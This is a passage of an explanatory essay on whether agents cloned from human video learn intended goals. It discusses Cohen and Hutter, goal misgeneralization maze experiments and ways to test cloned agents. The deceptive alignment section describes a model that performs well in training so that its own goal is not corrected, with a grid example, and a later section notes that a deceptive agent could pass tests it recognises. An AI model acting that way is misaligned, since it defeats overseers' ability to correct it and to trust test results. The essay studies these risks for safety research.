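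Christiano has also questioned what imitation means when a machine can't do what the person did. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in five seconds nine times out of ten and knocks them over the tenth time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. It would match the person one time in ten if it always knocked them over, and never if it always stacked them. The closest imitation is therefore a robot that always fails, even though the developers want it to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never did.

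This is a practical problem for robots trained on human video, because their bodies differ from ours. Developers can solve it by rewarding the robot for stacking the blocks, but then the robot is no longer a pure imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer applies to it.

### Deceptive alignment

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe a possibility they call deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well during training to protect a goal of its own. The model has learned to search for actions that serve this goal. If it can predict that training will change the goal whenever it performs badly, it can prevent the change by performing well until training ends.

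In one example, a robot runs through a small grid five times. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The developers can correct it only after the first two runs.

| Strategy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Times at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B immediately | B | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A | A | B | B | B | 3 |

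The robot does best by its own standard if it goes to A until the developers can no longer correct it. Hubinger and colleagues say this requires the robot to have a goal that extends beyond the next correction, to know something about what the training selects for, and to expect the corrections to stop eventually.

Cohen and Hutter object that the agent in the example was trained to achieve something, not to imitate. A deceptive imitator would need one part that works out what a person would do and another, with its own goal, that decides whether to pass the answer on. During training the second part must always pass the answer on, which does nothing to improve the predictions, so training would tend to replace it with something that does. They also see no reason for this part to believe in a world that continues after the current calculation ends. They admit that their point about training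 is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

Their objection seems strong for a policy cloned from stored video. The policy's predictions can't change the footage it sees later, so training doesn't favor goals that extend beyond the next correction. Hubinger and colleagues consider such goals most plausible where training encourages them, for instance because an agent's actions have effects that last from one run to the next.

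But people have long-term goals, and a model that predicts a volunteer's behavior over five years would probably have to represent those goals. Representing a goal is different from having it. For example, a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone.

### The village and the loot

Even without deception, an agent's behaviour can fit many different goals. Suppose some recordings show Minecraft players finding a village and trading with its inhabitants. One agent trained on this footage values loot and gives 100 points to the village's survival, while another values only the loot. The recordings contain no explosives, so the last row of the table describes an option that neither agent has seen.

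| Choice | Loot | Village survives | Score if the agent values the village | Score if it values only loot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with the villagers | 10 | Yes | 110 | 10 |
| Walk away | 0 | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Attack the village by hand | 3 | No | 3 | 3 |
| Blow up the village | 40 | No | 40 | 40 |

Without explosives, both agents trade every time. Once they have explosives, the first agent still trades and the second blows up the village.

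The recordings are consistent with a wide range of values an agent might place on the village, and more of the same footage would not narrow that range. Without explosives, trading is the best choice for any agent that values the village at more than −7 points, including one that would slightly prefer it gone. Only an agent that values the village at more than 30 points will spare it when explosives are available.

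A human player's mistakes offer some clues to their goals. When distracted, a player who cares about the village probably wanders off more often than they attack it, while one who cares only about loot may do the reverse. But a clone learns to make each mistake as often as people do, so its mistakes are evidence of the players' goals rather than its own.

### Why perfect observation is not enough

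In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that the problem remains even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour π, so that

p(R) = π

Planners can be irrational, as people are. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. A driver who rolls through stop signs may not care about stopping fully, or may care but be too impatient to do it. The driver could even want to crash but be so bad at it that they always choose the action least likely to cause a crash.

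One might hope to rule out the would-be crasher because the explanation is so contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and by that measure it is hardly more complicated than the sensible one. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few instructions to the program. Other absurd explanations are also short, such as a person who wants nothing and simply has a rule for every situation.

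Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation is likely to be more complicated than some absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's habits are mistakes. This step is less secure, because similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, since they could put every event into the starting conditions and leave the laws empty. But the reversed explanation is a problem even if this step fails.

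They conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions that we can't get from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

An imitator can copy human behaviour without distinguishing people's goals from their mistakes. An observer who knew how the imitator would behave in every situation could predict it perfectly without knowing its goal. But developers who want an agent to serve people's goals better than people do themselves have to decide which human habits express those goals and which are mistakes.

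### Colour, shape and the training seed

Maze experiments show that agents learn different goals when more than one goal fits their training. All these agents learned from reward instead of human examples, but if people in a video always walked to a yellow line, an imitator would also have trouble telling whether they wanted something yellow or something line-shaped.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the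 level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. In each experiment the agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. When choosing between a yellow gem and a red line, most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, although nearly all remained good at solving mazes.

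Some agents appeared to prefer shape and others colour, depending on the seed, but the apparent preference for shape seems to have been mostly another preference for colour. The agents receive each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the line in the green channel would go for a green line, and one that relied on the red channel would go for the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so something else also played a part.

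Among 512 agents trained from different random seeds to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one network in 500 has an unusual goal, a developer who trained and tested 20 would have a 96% chance of seeing none that do.

Two networks cloned from the same human video could differ in the same way. But human footage is much more varied than these mazes, and variety helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it.

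An agent's preferences can also be orderly outside its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, and most of them then learned to reach a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. They used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Observing enough of such an agent's unfamiliar choices therefore makes it possible to predict many others. Brown and Young also built a simple model that forecasts these preferences from an agent's training history.

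Shape usually influenced their agents' behaviour more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the opposite. So even this general tendency doesn't hold for all mazes and networks.

Values learned in the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. This slightly supports the hope that pretraining on human video has lasting effects. But both stages here were reward training, and unintended preferences could persist in the same way.

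### What would count as evidence

The most direct test is to put a cloned agent in a situation its footage did not cover, such as the village with explosives. If the agent spared the village in all of 300 games, researchers could be 95% confident that it would destroy the village in fewer than 1% of such games. They would also need to run the same test on people, because a faithful clone of players who blow up villages should blow them up too.

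If the agent did not use explosives to reach the loot, the reason would still be unclear. It might value the villagers or the buildings, or it might avoid explosives because nobody in its footage used them. Researchers could test which explanation is right by changing what the agent would have to destroy to reach the loot.

| Why the agent spared the village | Empty village | Villagers camping in the open |
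|---|---|---|
| It values the villagers | Blows it up | Spares them |
| It values the buildings | Spares it | Blows up the camp |
| It never uses explosives | Spares it | Spares them |

Such tests can separate only the goals that researchers think of. The red line and yellow gem seemed a fair test of colour against shape until Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried a green line. A test's result also applies only to the network tested, so developers should repeat the test if they retrain with a new seed.

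A deceptive agent that recognised the test would pass it, so researchers have reason to inspect the network as well. They could look for the part that represents whether villagers are present, alter it, and see whether the agent's choice changes. If the agent spares an empty village after they make the network represent villagers as present, that would be good evidence that villagers matter to its decision.

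Inspecting an agent's internals can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. In the coin game, the two parts learned different substitutes for the coin, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its reward estimates could have predicted the wrong action. Hubinger and colleagues add that a method of checking a model's internals may have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

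Developers should run all these tests again after any reward training. Cohen and Hutter limit their reassurance to imitators and want regulators to restrict highly capable agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward. For example, imagine a clone with explosives that blows up the village in one game in 1,000 and trades in the other 999. Developers then train it to maximise loot minus a penalty, which is its divergence from the original clone times a fixed multiplier. With a multiplier of 10, the trained agent will blow up the village in 2% of games, and with a multiplier of 3, it will do so in 96%.

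Even developers who want a pure imitator may find it hard to keep one. A cloned policy stops learning when its training ends, so a copy of a volunteer would gradually fall behind the volunteer, who keeps learning for years. Developers could keep it an imitator by training it on new recordings of people. If they let it learn from its own successes instead, it would become an agent trained on reward, even if they never wrote a reward function.
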